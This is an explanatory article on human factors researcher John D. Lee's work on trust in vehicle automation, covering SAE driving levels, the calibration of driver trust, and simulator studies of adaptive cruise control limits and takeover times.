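# John D. Lee on automated driving and driver trust

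## Lee's account of trust and the driver's job in an automated car

John D. Lee is a human factors engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who studies how people and machines work together. His main subject is trust in automation, meaning why people hand a task to a machine and whether they are right to. Many cars can now steer and hold their speed on a good road, but not on every road, so the driver has to know when to step in.

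Lee's doctoral dissertation at the University of Illinois, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), dealt with industrial automation rather than cars. It reports four experiments in which people operated a simulated pasteurization plant and could choose between manual and automatic control. He later taught at the University of Iowa and moved to Wisconsin in June 2009. *Industrial engineering professor provides national expertise on the driver distraction threat* (Knisely, 2009) reports that he began there with algorithms for detecting distracted drivers. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *John Lee* page now lists highly automated vehicles among his research domains, and Nissan, Toyota, GM and the US road-safety regulator NHTSA among his funders.

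### What the driver has to do at each level

The usual vocabulary for automated cars comes from the engineering standards body SAE. Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). The levels describe features, not whole cars, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in a village.

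On an ordinary motorway trip, a commuter might follow a lorry for a while, pass roadworks where the lane markings are half worn away, sit in a traffic jam and leave at her exit.

At Level 1 the car handles either steering or speed. With adaptive cruise control (ACC) on, it keeps a set gap behind the lorry while the driver steers and watches the road. At Level 2 the car adds lane centering, which steers to keep it in the middle of its lane. Her feet are now off the pedals and her hands have little to do, but she is still the driver. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout by the education group PAVE, tells drivers at this level that they must supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate as needed. She has to notice if the car loses the lane markings at the roadworks and drifts, because she isn't guaranteed a warning.

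The driver's job changes at Level 3, where the car watches the road as well as driving. One standard example is a "traffic jam chauffeur", which does both as long as the jam lasts. The driver may look away but not sleep, because NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* says she must be available to take over upon request. At Level 4, the car drives within its set conditions, and she never has to take over to keep it safe. If those conditions cover only the motorway, she may still have to drive from the exit to her office. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* distinguishes prompts to drive that she must follow to stay safe from those she must follow to reach her destination. A Level 3 driver may face either kind, but a Level 4 passenger faces only the second, and ignoring it will make her late.

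Lee has criticized the habit of thinking about automation only in terms of "who does what", in a commentary quoted by EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. The levels of automation do at least specify what the driver is responsible for at any moment, but not whether she will do it.

### Trust and reliance

Lee's answer begins with *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review he wrote with Katrina See at Iowa. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. The commuter's goal is to arrive unhurt, she can't be certain what the car's sensors have picked up, and she will be in the car if it crashes. She would not need to trust the car if either the uncertainty or the vulnerability were absent.

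Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behavior of letting the automation do the task. Lee and See borrow the distinction from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who held that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behavior if circumstances allow. Trust and reliance often diverge. A driver may trust lane centering but leave it off because her exit is a minute away. Another may distrust adaptive cruise control but turn it on because she is tired and trusts her own driving even less. Researchers therefore can't infer how much drivers trust a system from how often they turn it on, which is one reason they measure trust and reliance separately.

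What does the attitude rest on? Lee and See reduce a long list of proposals to three kinds of information.

- **Performance** is what the automation does. ACC has slowed smoothly behind the last fifty lorries, so the driver expects it to slow behind the next.
- **Process** is how the automation works. A driver who knows that ACC depends on sensors detecting the vehicle ahead can work out that thick fog might defeat it, even if she has never used it in fog.
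- **Purpose** is why the designers built it. A driver who has read that lane centering is for clearly marked main roads has some reason to trust it there before she has driven a mile.

People draw inferences from one basis for trust to another, and trust suffers when these bases conflict. Trust is also more fragile when it has only one basis. If a driver trusts adaptive cruise control (ACC) purely because it has always worked, a single late brake can greatly reduce her trust, but it needn't if she also understands why the system braked late.

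Trust between people often begins with experience of how the other person behaves and only later becomes something like faith. With machines the order can be reversed. Lee and See cite an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose started with a lot of faith in it. A car buyer is in much the same position, because she sees the brochure before she has any experience with the car.

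Lee and See think that trust is ultimately a feeling. Reasoning and rules of thumb about what sort of machine this is also contribute to it, but they hold that feeling influences reasoning more than the reverse.

### When trust fits and when it doesn't

Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Overtrust tends to produce misuse, where people rely on automation in situations it can't handle. Distrust tends to produce disuse, where people reject automation that would have helped. The terms misuse and disuse come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before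 running aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected their automated controllers. On the road, misuse is relying on lane centering in a bend too sharp for it to handle, and disuse is switching ACC off permanently after one rough stop.

Calibration alone is too coarse, because a system's capability varies. Resolution describes how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If ACC handles nearly everything in clear weather but far less in fog, and a driver's trust slips only from "high" to "fairly high", her trust has poor resolution. Specificity describes how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. With high functional specificity, she can trust ACC and doubt lane centering in the same car. With high temporal specificity, her trust drops when fog comes down and recovers when it lifts.

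Lee and See therefore advise, "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." Making drivers more trusting helps only if they trusted the car too little before. Lee and See also suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better if people can understand it.

### The feedback loop

The parts fit together in a loop. For a driver with ACC it runs like this:

1. **Information.** She picks up information about the system from the display, the feel of the braking, the handbook and her friends' stories, and forms beliefs about what it can do.
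2. **Trust.** Those beliefs produce a level of trust.
3. **Intention.** Trust combines with her confidence in her own driving, her workload, the risk she perceives and the bother of setting the system up. Out of this comes an intention to use it or not.
4. **Reliance.** She switches it on, unless something gets in the way, such as a lack of time or a wrong setting.
5. **New information.** With ACC running, she sees how it handles the next lorry, and her beliefs change accordingly.

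In Lee's pasteurization plant, a fault reduced trust most sharply at once, but the effect lingered over several trials, and trust took time to recover after the fault had gone. A statistical model using trust, self-confidence and individual bias explained about 61% to 87% of the variance in how much operators used the automatic controllers. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) still described research on moment-to-moment changes in trust as limited, but listed among that research's main findings that trust rises after automation succeeds and falls after it fails.

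The loop can also keep a driver from correcting her distrust. If she distrusts ACC, she won't use it, and she won't find out that she is wrong because ACC does nothing she can observe when it is off. By contrast, she can ignore a blind spot warning and still judge it by looking over her shoulder to see whether it was right. With ACC, two drivers who start with almost the same trust can end up with very different levels of trust because one happened to turn the system on and the other didn't.

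Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, turned this into equations. Write C for the automation's true capability, B for the person's belief about it, T for trust and S for self-confidence. At each time step n, leaving out random noise:

- Automation on: B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₁) × [C(n−1) − B(n−1)]
- Automation off: B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₀) × [B(0) − B(n−1)]
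- Trust: T(n) = (1−s) × T(n−1) + s × B(n)
- Preference for automation: P(n) = T(n) − S(n)

b₁ is larger when the display is less clear, b₀ sets how fast belief returns to its starting point, and s sets how quickly trust follows belief. The person switches to automation when P rises above a threshold θ and back to manual control when P falls below −θ. Between those values, she stays in whichever mode she was using.

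When the automation is off, the equation for belief does not include C, the automation's true capability, so the driver's belief does not respond to changes in it. In an invented example, a driver rates ACC at 0.4 and herself at 0.6, and then a software update raises ACC's true capability to 0.9. As long as she leaves ACC off, her belief stays at 0.4 and her preference at −0.2 despite the update. If a passenger persuades her to switch it on, a preference of −0.2 is not low enough to make her switch it off again, using the values Gao and Lee chose for their plant (b₁ = 2, s = 0.5, θ = 0.27). Over the next three steps, her belief rises to 0.65, 0.78 and 0.84, and her trust to 0.53, 0.65 and 0.74. By the second step, she prefers ACC to her own driving.

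Gao and Lee's own simulation shows the same pattern. After the automation failed and recovered, simulated operators who could always see its condition started using it again sooner than those who could see its condition only while using it. This difference may explain why trust recovered quickly in some earlier experiments and not in others.

I would not rely on the model's exact numbers, and car designers shouldn't either. Gao and Lee tested it against data from 24 people running a simulated juice plant rather than driving, and they chose some of the parameters by searching for a good fit. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in reliance. They acknowledge that a good fit is not a sufficient test and that reducing capability to one number is crude. Real drivers also have sources of information that the equations omit. Lee and See stress that reputation and gossip can change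 trust without any direct contact, so a neighbor's enthusiasm might get our driver to try ACC again. But while the system stays off, she can't learn from her own driving that it has improved.

### The right trust on the wrong road

A driver who uses the system every day has a different problem. What she learns depends on where she drives.

A driver's mental model is her understanding of what the system does, how it works and where it stops working. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, tested drivers in a simulated Level 2 car in four situations where such systems can fail: bends, erased road markings, traffic jams and fog. In a sharp bend, lane centering can hand the steering back to the driver while ACC keeps controlling the speed. A driver who thinks the whole system is either on or off will then be wrong about either the steering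 or the speed.

After two hundred trips at Level 2 on a straight, well-marked motorway, the commuter trusts the system, and she is right to, because it works there. She then takes a winding road with worn lane markings and trusts it just as much, although it is less capable on that road. She never learned its limits on the motorway. In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacks temporal specificity because it reflects how the system has performed over the long run instead of what it can do on this road.

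Telling drivers about the automation's limits helps less than one would hope. Monsaingeon and colleagues gave some of their 40 volunteers an interface that indicated when the automation was nearing its limits. Those volunteers understood the automation better, but did not necessarily drive better when it handed back control.

Complacency, which means watching an automated system less closely than its limits require, makes the mismatch harder to discover. Lee and See describe a cycle that could produce it, in which people who trust a system watch it less, notice fewer faults, and so trust it more. Lee's dissertation fits the first step, since his operators more often checked the automation they distrusted. The other laboratory evidence that Lee and See review, much of it from simulated flight tasks, suggests that being busy makes people much worse at catching failures. People who had only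 the automation to watch caught almost all of its failures, while those who also had other tasks missed many more. Experienced pilots did no better. Ten minutes of doing the monitoring by hand substantially improved detection afterwards.

In one experiment cited by Lee and See, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of failures under constant reliability, while low scorers detected 18.7%, so complacency should not be treated as a personality flaw of trusting people. Neville Moray, who supervised Lee's dissertation, argued that if failures are rare and checking takes effort, an operator who checks only occasionally may be striking the best balance. That is a reasonable defense in a juice plant, but a driver using Level 2 automation has a duty to supervise constantly, however rarely the car goes wrong.

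## Lee's perspective articles on how drivers and automation should work together

Merat and Lee (2012), in *Preface to the Special Section on Human Factors and Automation in Vehicles*, argued that drivers sometimes can't act in time when the car goes wrong. In those cases, a duty to supervise constantly is of little use. Natasha Merat, of the University of Leeds, and Lee wrote the preface to introduce ten papers by European and North American researchers in the journal *Human Factors*.

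### Automation hands back the hardest driving

Merat and Lee argue that automation changes the driver's role, and that drivers adapt to it over time in ways designers may not expect. They therefore reject the view that driving is a list of tasks, where the car can take over steering and speed while the driver carries on with the rest. Drivers are often already acting in other roles, such as an office worker on a conference call or a mother looking after a child. Those roles will displace driving further if the car seems to have it under control.

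The articles center on an irony that Lisanne Bainbridge described in her 1983 paper on automation. Automation handles the least demanding driving, which encourages drivers to disengage, but then requires them to take over when driving is most difficult. The problem is worst on motorways, where drivers are most likely to rely fully on the automation and also have to regain control fastest. They may need to act within milliseconds, but a driver who has stopped following the road may need seconds to re-engage, and a car at 120 km/h travels 33 meters per second. *Driving Automation and Autonomy*, a journal editorial, attributes the delay to the time a driver's pool of attention takes to grow to the size that manual driving requires.

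Several of the ten papers support this. In Merat's own study, drivers who were busy with another task when a critical incident occurred were overwhelmed and responded late. Carsten and colleagues found that drivers watched an in-car DVD more as automation increased, especially when the car helped with the steering. Neubauer and colleagues found that drivers who could choose when to use the automation were as stressed and tired as drivers who had no choice, and that tired drivers were more likely to switch it on.

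Most of the manuscripts submitted for the special section covered a collision warning or ACC on its own. These systems are Level 0 or Level 1 on today's SAE scale, which was not introduced until 2014. Merat and Lee acknowledge that very few dealt with highly automated driving and that much of what researchers knew about it came from aviation and process control.

Their argument also doesn't mean that automation makes driving more dangerous overall. They report that driver assistance generally reduced crashes in a four-year European field project. In another of the ten papers, an automatic braking system responded earlier and more effectively than drivers to unexpected braking ahead. The irony applies when the driver has to step in for the automation, and much less when the automation is the backup.

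### Automating the task or supporting the driver

Merat and Lee distinguish an "automate" design philosophy, in which the car takes over a task and the driver supervises, from a "support" philosophy, in which the driver keeps doing the task with the car's help.

Their best example of support is a steering wheel by Mulder, Abbink and Boer. As the car enters a bend, the automation works out the best steering angle and the wheel pushes gently toward it. The driver feels the push in her hands and can go along with it or resist. Mulder and colleagues define the automation's authority as the stiffness of the wheel around that angle. In its simplest form, this works like a spring:

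- Push on the wheel = stiffness × (automation's angle − driver's angle)

If the stiffness is low, a driver who is five degrees off feels only a slight force. As the stiffness rises, she needs more effort to hold her own line, until the car is in effect steering itself. At moderate settings, she is already steering when the automation makes a mistake, so she doesn't have to re-engage.

But the help has to come at the right time. Dijksterhuis and colleagues found that a system that guided drivers only when they exceeded safety thresholds improved their lane keeping. A version that did not adapt to the driver, much like an ordinary lane-departure warning, did not help.

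Even with support, a driver who must keep steering gets less rest than one whose car steers for her. Researchers have not settled whether drivers and automation should share tasks or trade them. Abbink, who helped develop the steering wheel, was still debating the choice a decade later in de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, which calls it a major question for the field.

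Merat and Lee argue that the more control designers give the automation, the more responsibility they must accept. Level 2 fits poorly with this principle because the car controls both steering and speed while the driver remains responsible for everything.

Merat and Lee write that automation might compensate for fatigue, alcohol, inexperience or the cognitive decline of old age, but that drivers with these problems may also be the worst at stepping in. Rose (2026) reports in *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety* that older Americans, including 89-year-old Joan Spalding of Colorado, are using Tesla's system to keep driving later in life. The system is Level 2, so they have to supervise it constantly, and safety experts told Rose that Tesla may be overselling what its cars can do.

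### "Who does what" and "how to work together"

Merat and Lee also wondered how other people on the road would respond to automated cars that broke the unwritten rules of driving. Lee took up this wider question in a 2018 article, *Perspectives on Automotive Automation and Autonomy*. *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, 2018) summarizes the article as contrasting two ways of thinking about automation.

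In the "who does what" view, designers break driving into subtasks and assign each to the person or the machine. They consider one driver and one system, such as adaptive cruise control (ACC). The SAE levels follow this view.

In the "how to work together" view, people and machines coordinate the driving, and designers have to consider a whole network. Lee showed his diagram of that network again in a 2019 talk, *Trust, Control, and Communication in the Transport Network*. The network includes the driver, the automated systems in her car, other road users, other automated vehicles and an external operator. That operator might be a person who steers from a wheel attached to a computer in a data center, as *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* describes.

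Seppelt and colleagues, most of them at MIT's AgeLab, explain why the subtasks are hard to divide between driver and car. At Level 2 the driver must watch for hazards and respond to them, but responding means braking or steering, which designers have given to the car. She also tends to watch less well once she no longer controls the car from moment to moment. And she takes on new work, such as checking on the automation and deciding whether the road suits it.

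In an invented case, the commuter has left the motorway with her Level 2 system still on, and a man is waiting at a pedestrian crossing.

On the "who does what" view, the car controls speed and steering, and the driver must spot the man and brake if the car doesn't. At Level 3 the car would watch for him itself, and at Level 4 it would do so without the driver as a backup. This view makes clear whose job it is to avoid hitting the man, but it includes him only as an object to detect.

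On the "how to work together" view, the pedestrian is making decisions too. He can't tell whether a person or a computer is controlling the car. Its software brakes late, so the car approaches at a steady speed and he steps back from the curb. The car stops and the commuter inside waves him across, but as he sets off, the car detects an empty road and starts to pull away. He is now in danger, even though the car braked when it should have and the commuter saw him. One remedy is to make the car slow down earlier, so that he can see it is giving way.

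In his 2019 talk, Lee argues that people control a vehicle partly to achieve their own goals and partly to signal their intentions to others, and that a pedestrian can read those intentions from the car's timing, distance and movement. He calls on designers to consider the trust of "incidental users", people who deal with the automation without choosing it. The man at the crossing meets both of Lee and See's conditions for trust, since he is uncertain what the car will do and vulnerable if he guesses wrong.

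### The argument with Kaber

Lee's article was one of several replies to a paper by David Kaber, an engineer then at North Carolina State University. Kaber acknowledged that experiments on levels of automation had produced conflicting results, but he wanted to refine the levels rather than abandon them. EE World reports, for instance, that he wanted the human more involved in navigation and monitoring at Level 3 than SAE does. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) explains that he wants designers to be able to look up how each division of tasks affects a driver's performance, workload and awareness, both in normal driving and when something goes wrong.

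Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, thought this was hopeless. They study complex industrial work such as running nuclear plants, and they reexamined a 2014 review of 18 experiments that Kaber's side could cite in support of levels. Only four of the 18 included participants other than students. They added their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators to those four. Of the 15 correlations between the degree of automation and some outcome, such as workload or performance, 12 were zero.

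This evidence is weaker than it looks. The method gives a zero when a study finds no statistically significant difference, so a small study could miss a real effect, and Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the method. None of the five experiments involved cars. Jamieson and Skraaning also concede that levels may allow useful predictions for simple work. It is unclear whether supervising a Level 2 car counts as simple, because the controls are simple but the driver must also watch complex traffic.

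Their evidence from practice is more persuasive. Several airlines based policies on a fixed ladder of automation levels and later dropped those policies, because pilots combine the autopilot, autothrottle and other features in ways that don't form a ladder. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody did. Cars may have a similar problem, since the SAE levels leave out automatic emergency braking, which might save the man at the crossing.

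Lee took a milder position. He wrote that the levels framework "may not be sufficient for many systems", as quoted in EE World, and that looking from several perspectives may work better than fine-tuning one. This also fits a warning from Jamieson and Skraaning, who feared that researchers would replace levels with another single idea and named trust as a candidate. Lee and See's own theory avoids that mistake because it includes workload and self-confidence, along with trust, as influences on reliance.

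In 2019, Kaber proposed a plan for designing automated systems that drew on nearly everyone's approach. Engineers would use levels of automation at the concept stage and add Lee's network analysis from detailed design onward. This is a reasonable compromise, but it may introduce the network analysis too late. If a company has already decided what its car will do at crossings, it may be expensive to discover then that pedestrians can't tell when the car is giving way.

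### Are levels any use to drivers?

The best case for levels of automation is only that they help people agree on what a system has to do. Shladover and Bishop made this case in *Road Transport Automation as a Public–Private Enterprise*, prepared for a 2015 EU–US symposium. They knew that some human factors experts disliked levels, and they accepted that responsibility might shift between driver and car in particular products, but they still thought levels "a useful simplification." Regulators need something like this. If the car hits the man at the crossing, a court will want to know who was supposed to brake, which Lee's network diagram doesn't settle.

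Cars at the same level can still have little in common. In an example from a 2020 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and slow shuttles on their own track at Heathrow Airport are both Level 4. The article also criticizes the use of the levels to describe software, journeys and drivers' responsibilities as well as vehicles. Drivers also switch between levels during a trip, as *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) points out while accepting that the levels help regulators and manufacturers.

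Seppelt and colleagues surveyed 292 people online in July 2018 to see whether ordinary drivers understand SAE's terms and definitions. Of these, 111 read SAE's versions and 181 read alternatives meant for consumers. For each of six types of automation, respondents ticked the tasks they would have to perform themselves: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the environment, responding in an emergency, or none of these. They got a point for each of the five boxes they correctly ticked or left blank.

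The average score was 2.77 out of 5. Someone who flipped a coin for each box would get about 2.5.

Plainer language didn't fix this. The best of the new terms did better than SAE's for two types of automation, worse for two, and made no significant difference for the other two. Those last two included Level 2, where "Supervised Driving" did no better than "Partial Driving Automation". The Level 2 result matters most in practice because most US cars with automation are Level 2, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *What were they thinking?* (2026).

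The questions may have caused some of the confusion. Among the new terms, the three names for a car that drives itself only in limited conditions, such as on highways, scored lowest, from 1.35 to 1.62. The right answer was that the person does nothing, but a respondent who ticked "steer" may have been thinking of the rest of the trip. The sample was also unusual, since respondents were in their early sixties on average and were recruited through MIT's own websites.

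Seppelt and colleagues concluded that consumers may need only two words, "driving" and "riding". People did best at the two ends of the scale, which gives the idea some support, but the survey didn't test those words. Level 3 would also remain awkward, because the person in the seat would be "driving" even though she is allowed to look away from the road.

Streetsblog SF's *Study most drivers don't know the difference between AVs and driver assistance* (2021) reports a survey in which only 37% of drivers understood what an autonomous car can and can't do. The figure for Tesla owners was 32%, and people who said they knew "a great deal" did worse than others.

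### What Lee has said in public

Lee had warned about this confusion before the dispute over levels. In *The Human Side of Vehicle Technology*, his written testimony for the Senate Commerce Committee's 2013 hearing *The Road Ahead*, he compared automated cars to paper towel dispensers. Some dispensers roll out a towel when you wave, while others require you to press a button, and waving at the wrong kind is merely embarrassing. In a car, he said, such confusion can be deadly. A driver can turn off a push-button ignition with one press when the car is parked, but must press and hold the button when the car is moving. She may not know this if the car is accelerating out of control.

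His larger worry was that automation would free drivers to play with the entertainment system and then unexpectedly hand control back. He thought teenagers were especially at risk, because they multitask heavily and are worse at anticipating hazards. He predicted that within fifteen years Americans would probably be discussing whether to let people drive at all. Until cars took over completely, he said, the critical challenge was to design them so that drivers understood what the cars could and couldn't do.

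By November 2017, Lee was also arguing that driver education and licensing may become more important as automation spreads, because automation "has a strong tendency to surprise people with unexpected behavior", according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The Rev-Up*. The irony from 2012 supports his argument. If drivers handle only the hardest moments, they need to be good at them but will have had less practice. Kaber similarly warns that drivers could lose the skill of handling moderate hazards faster than engineers can automate it.

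Casner and Hutchins (2019), in *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, looked to aviation for minimum training standards. Pilots had needed to know more about how their automation worked than experts had expected. Drivers would presumably need some of this knowledge too, and they get far less training than pilots.

The researchers in the Streetsblog SF report found that drivers stayed complacent even after they learned what their cars could actually do. In his 2019 talk, Lee placed more of the responsibility on design. He wanted vehicles to show how capable they are by the way they drive, and people to keep some way to direct even a car that drives itself.

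## Simulator experiments on system limits and taking back control

A driver who supervises adaptive cruise control (ACC) has to know what it can't do, and many owners don't. When NHTSA studied early adopters of ACC, only two participants understood that the system in their own car did not detect stopped vehicles. Even so, only one driver failed to respond to the system's alerts when a critical event exceeded ACC's limits. But misunderstanding the system can be dangerous. In a 1995 study by Nilsson, drivers approaching a stationary queue failed to step in because they believed ACC would deal with it.

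Lee worked on this problem at Iowa with Bobbie Seppelt, whose doctorate he supervised. Their experiments used ACC alone, which is Level 1 automation, so the drivers steered throughout.

### Rain and hard braking

In *Driver Distraction and Reliance* (2005), Seppelt, Lees and Lee put 16 drivers aged 25 to 40 in a simulator with an ACC system that could fail in two ways. In heavy traffic, the car ahead braked harder than ACC could. ACC had only a third of the car's braking power, or 0.28 g, which slows the car by about 2.7 m/s each second. In rain, the radar temporarily lost the car ahead, so ACC sped the car up as if the road were empty. Both problems worsened for 90 seconds and then eased over the next 90.

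Each participant drove for 18 minutes without ACC and 18 minutes with ACC that they could switch on or off, while answering spoken questions about restaurants. When driving manually, they had to keep a time headway (the distance to the car ahead divided by their own speed) of about 1.5 seconds, which is about 37 meters at 55 mph.

| | Manual drive | ACC on | ACC available but off |
|---|---|---|---|
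| Traffic: time to brake | 2.13 s | 3.22 s | 2.17 s |
| Traffic: headway when braking | 1.22 s | 3.29 s | 1.48 s |
| Traffic: collisions | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Rain: time to brake | 8.42 s | 5.48 s | 6.62 s |
| Rain: headway when braking | 1.55 s | 1.87 s | 2.36 s |
| Rain: collisions | 3 | 1 | 3 |

In traffic, drivers using ACC took about a second longer to brake, a difference just short of statistical significance. They still had more room when they did brake, because ACC had already started slowing the car. In rain, ACC gave no clear safety benefit, since it can't brake for a car it hasn't detected. (The braking times in rain are long because the car ahead slowed gradually.)

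The collision counts in traffic probably make ACC look safer than it was. Drivers chose when to use it, so they spent less time with it on than they spent in the manual drive, and they could switch it off when it performed badly.

Drivers also used ACC less after it had recovered than they had at the same level of performance while it was getting worse. Gao and Lee's equations produce this kind of lag. In traffic, drivers kept ACC on until it had become much worse, but they stopped using it more readily in rain. Rain gives drivers a visible reason to doubt ACC, but they can't easily see that the next car will brake harder than 0.28 g.

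### Showing drivers the limits

In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2006) built a display meant to show drivers the limits of ACC before the system reached them. The display ran all the time instead of sounding an alarm when something went wrong.

The display was a single yellow shape on a 7-inch dashboard screen. The shape sank toward the bottom of the screen as headway shrank, widened as the difference in speed between the two cars increased, and grew taller as the time to collision fell. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a driver 40 meters behind a lorry and closing at 8 m/s has five seconds.

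When the driver was catching up with the car ahead or matching its speed, the shape was a downward-pointing triangle, like a yield sign. When the car ahead was pulling away, the shape became a trapezoid. Dashed lines marked the 1.5-second headway and the limit of ACC's braking power, so a driver could watch the triangle grow toward the lines and brake before it crossed them. The color faded toward gray as the rain got worse, and the shape froze whenever the radar lost the car ahead.

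Twenty-four drivers each made four 20-minute drives, two manual and two with ACC available. Some had the display and others did not. In the worst traffic events, the car ahead braked at 0.75 g for a second and slowed by about 7.4 m/s, while ACC could slow the driver's car by only 2.7 m/s in that time.

In traffic, drivers with the display braked sooner, and at a headway of about 1.5 seconds however severe the event was. Drivers without it reacted more slowly as events became more severe, and they had five collisions, compared with none for drivers with the display. Watching the shape didn't seem to overload anyone, since drivers with the display answered the restaurant questions faster in rain (2.9 seconds against 4.1) and no less accurately.

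In rain, the display had no significant effect on how drivers responded to failures. Drivers mostly switched ACC off when it rained, so they experienced few failures. Seppelt and Lee also think the fading color made it harder to notice the frozen shape, which was the better clue.

The traffic result is less impressive in another of Seppelt and Lee's analyses. They classified every switch from ACC to manual control as safe or unsafe, based on how close the car ahead was and how fast the gap was closing. In traffic, 34 of the 49 switches by drivers with the display were unsafe, compared with 31 of 40 for drivers without it. Across rain and traffic together, the display did not significantly change the proportion of safe switches. It seems to have added some early interventions without removing many of the late ones.

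The failures were also far more common than on real roads. Each ACC drive had up to 44 of them in 12 minutes of bad conditions, or about one every 16 seconds. Seppelt and Lee argue that this may understate the display's value, because drivers who rarely see a failure become less watchful and need more help. But those drivers may also stop looking at the display, because they have little reason to check it when their ACC has worked for months.

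The 2006 experiment compared the display with no display, so it couldn't show whether a continuous display was better than an ordinary warning. Seppelt and Lee (2019) made that comparison in *Keeping the driver in the loop*, using 48 drivers across two simulator experiments with ACC. Drivers with continuous feedback relied on ACC more appropriately than drivers with warnings, acted more often before a failure became urgent, and understood the system better. In the second experiment, a display combining sight and sound worked better than one using either alone.

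Continuous feedback on a visual display takes the driver's eyes off the road, and a complicated display takes effort to interpret. Seppelt and Lee conclude that these demands depend on whether the information is visual or auditory and on how complex its features are. The yellow shape kept the effort down by combining three measurements in one picture, so drivers didn't have to do arithmetic.

In her dissertation, *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback* (2009), Seppelt links the display to Lee and See's three bases of trust (performance, process and purpose). A continuous display shows the driver how the system behaves as it approaches a limit, including the many times it handles the situation, whereas a warning signals only that the system has reached a limit.

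Some evidence suggests that the idea carries over to Level 3. In *Using Human–Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Driving*, Shull, Gaspar and colleagues gave drivers different amounts of feedback about the automation's confidence. Their findings suggest that three-stage feedback using both sound and visuals may improve later takeovers, compared with visual feedback alone or no feedback. Monsaingeon and colleagues got mixed results with a reliability display at Level 2, which is a reason for caution.

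### How long a takeover takes

A Level 3 driver may be reading when the car issues a takeover request, so she needs time to re-engage. The time budget is the time available for this, and the takeover time is how long she takes.

In *Designing for the Extremes*, DinparastDjadid, Lee and colleagues (2021) measured takeover times in the University of Iowa's most advanced driving simulator, a real car cab inside a moving dome with the road projected all around it. They planned for 72 drivers aged 18 to 61 but recruited 76 because they had to replace four. The drivers answered trivia questions on a tablet while the car drove itself at Level 3.

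Each driver had a time budget of 3, 6 or 9 seconds and went through ten events, five in visually simple surroundings and five in busy ones. The events were a slow vehicle ahead, a lane change by the vehicle ahead that suddenly revealed a stopped car, a work zone, a pedestrian crossing in a work zone, and a failure that let the car drift out of its lane. Timing ended when the driver first steered or braked by more than a small threshold.

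The researchers removed unusable responses, including those of drivers who had acted before the request, leaving 648 takeover times that ranged from 0.17 to 6.47 seconds. Drivers took over faster in busy surroundings, averaging 1.52 seconds compared with 1.88 in simple ones. The researchers had expected the opposite and suggest that a busy scene may have felt more urgent.

Drivers responded most slowly to the revealed stopped car, taking 2.34 seconds on average. A driver who looked up at the request saw an ordinary vehicle ahead and no reason to hurry. For this event, 85% of responses came within 3.72 seconds, which is 1.38 seconds longer than the mean. At 55 mph, a car travels about 34 meters in that extra time.

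A driver who takes 3.72 seconds to take over is too late if the budget is 3 seconds. But the 3.72-second figure combines all three budgets, and people respond faster when they have less time, so it doesn't show that 15% of drivers with the 3-second budget were too late. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers took 2.1 seconds on average with a 5-second budget and 2.9 seconds with a 7-second one. A slower takeover can be a good sign if the driver is using the extra time to look around.

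### Why the mean is the wrong target

DinparastDjadid and colleagues found that every earlier takeover-time study they could identify had focused on the mean. But drivers who take over slowly are the most likely to crash, and the mean may not show how slow they are.

Suppose a carmaker tests two designs for a takeover request on ten drivers each, giving them 5 seconds to take back control.

| Design | Takeover times (s) | Mean | Median | Too late |
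|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6, 2.7, 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| B | 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.5, 2.6, 2.8, 5.5, 6.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2 |

A and B have the same mean, and B has the better median, but two of B's ten drivers run out of time. The 85th percentile, which is the ninth of the ten times in each row, is 3.3 seconds for A and 5.5 seconds for B.

Quantile regression estimates how conditions such as the time budget change a chosen percentile. Ordinary regression looks for the prediction with the smallest total squared error, which gives the mean. Quantile regression uses a different penalty, or loss function. For the 85th percentile, it is:

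- If the driver is slower than predicted: 0.85 × the error in seconds
- If the driver is faster than predicted: 0.15 × the error in seconds

The penalty for guessing too low is therefore almost six times the penalty for guessing too high, which pushes the prediction up until only about 15% of drivers are slower than it. For design B, a prediction of 3.0 seconds has a total penalty of 5.70, while 5.5 seconds has the lowest possible penalty, 4.45. With equal weights of 0.5, the same method gives the median.

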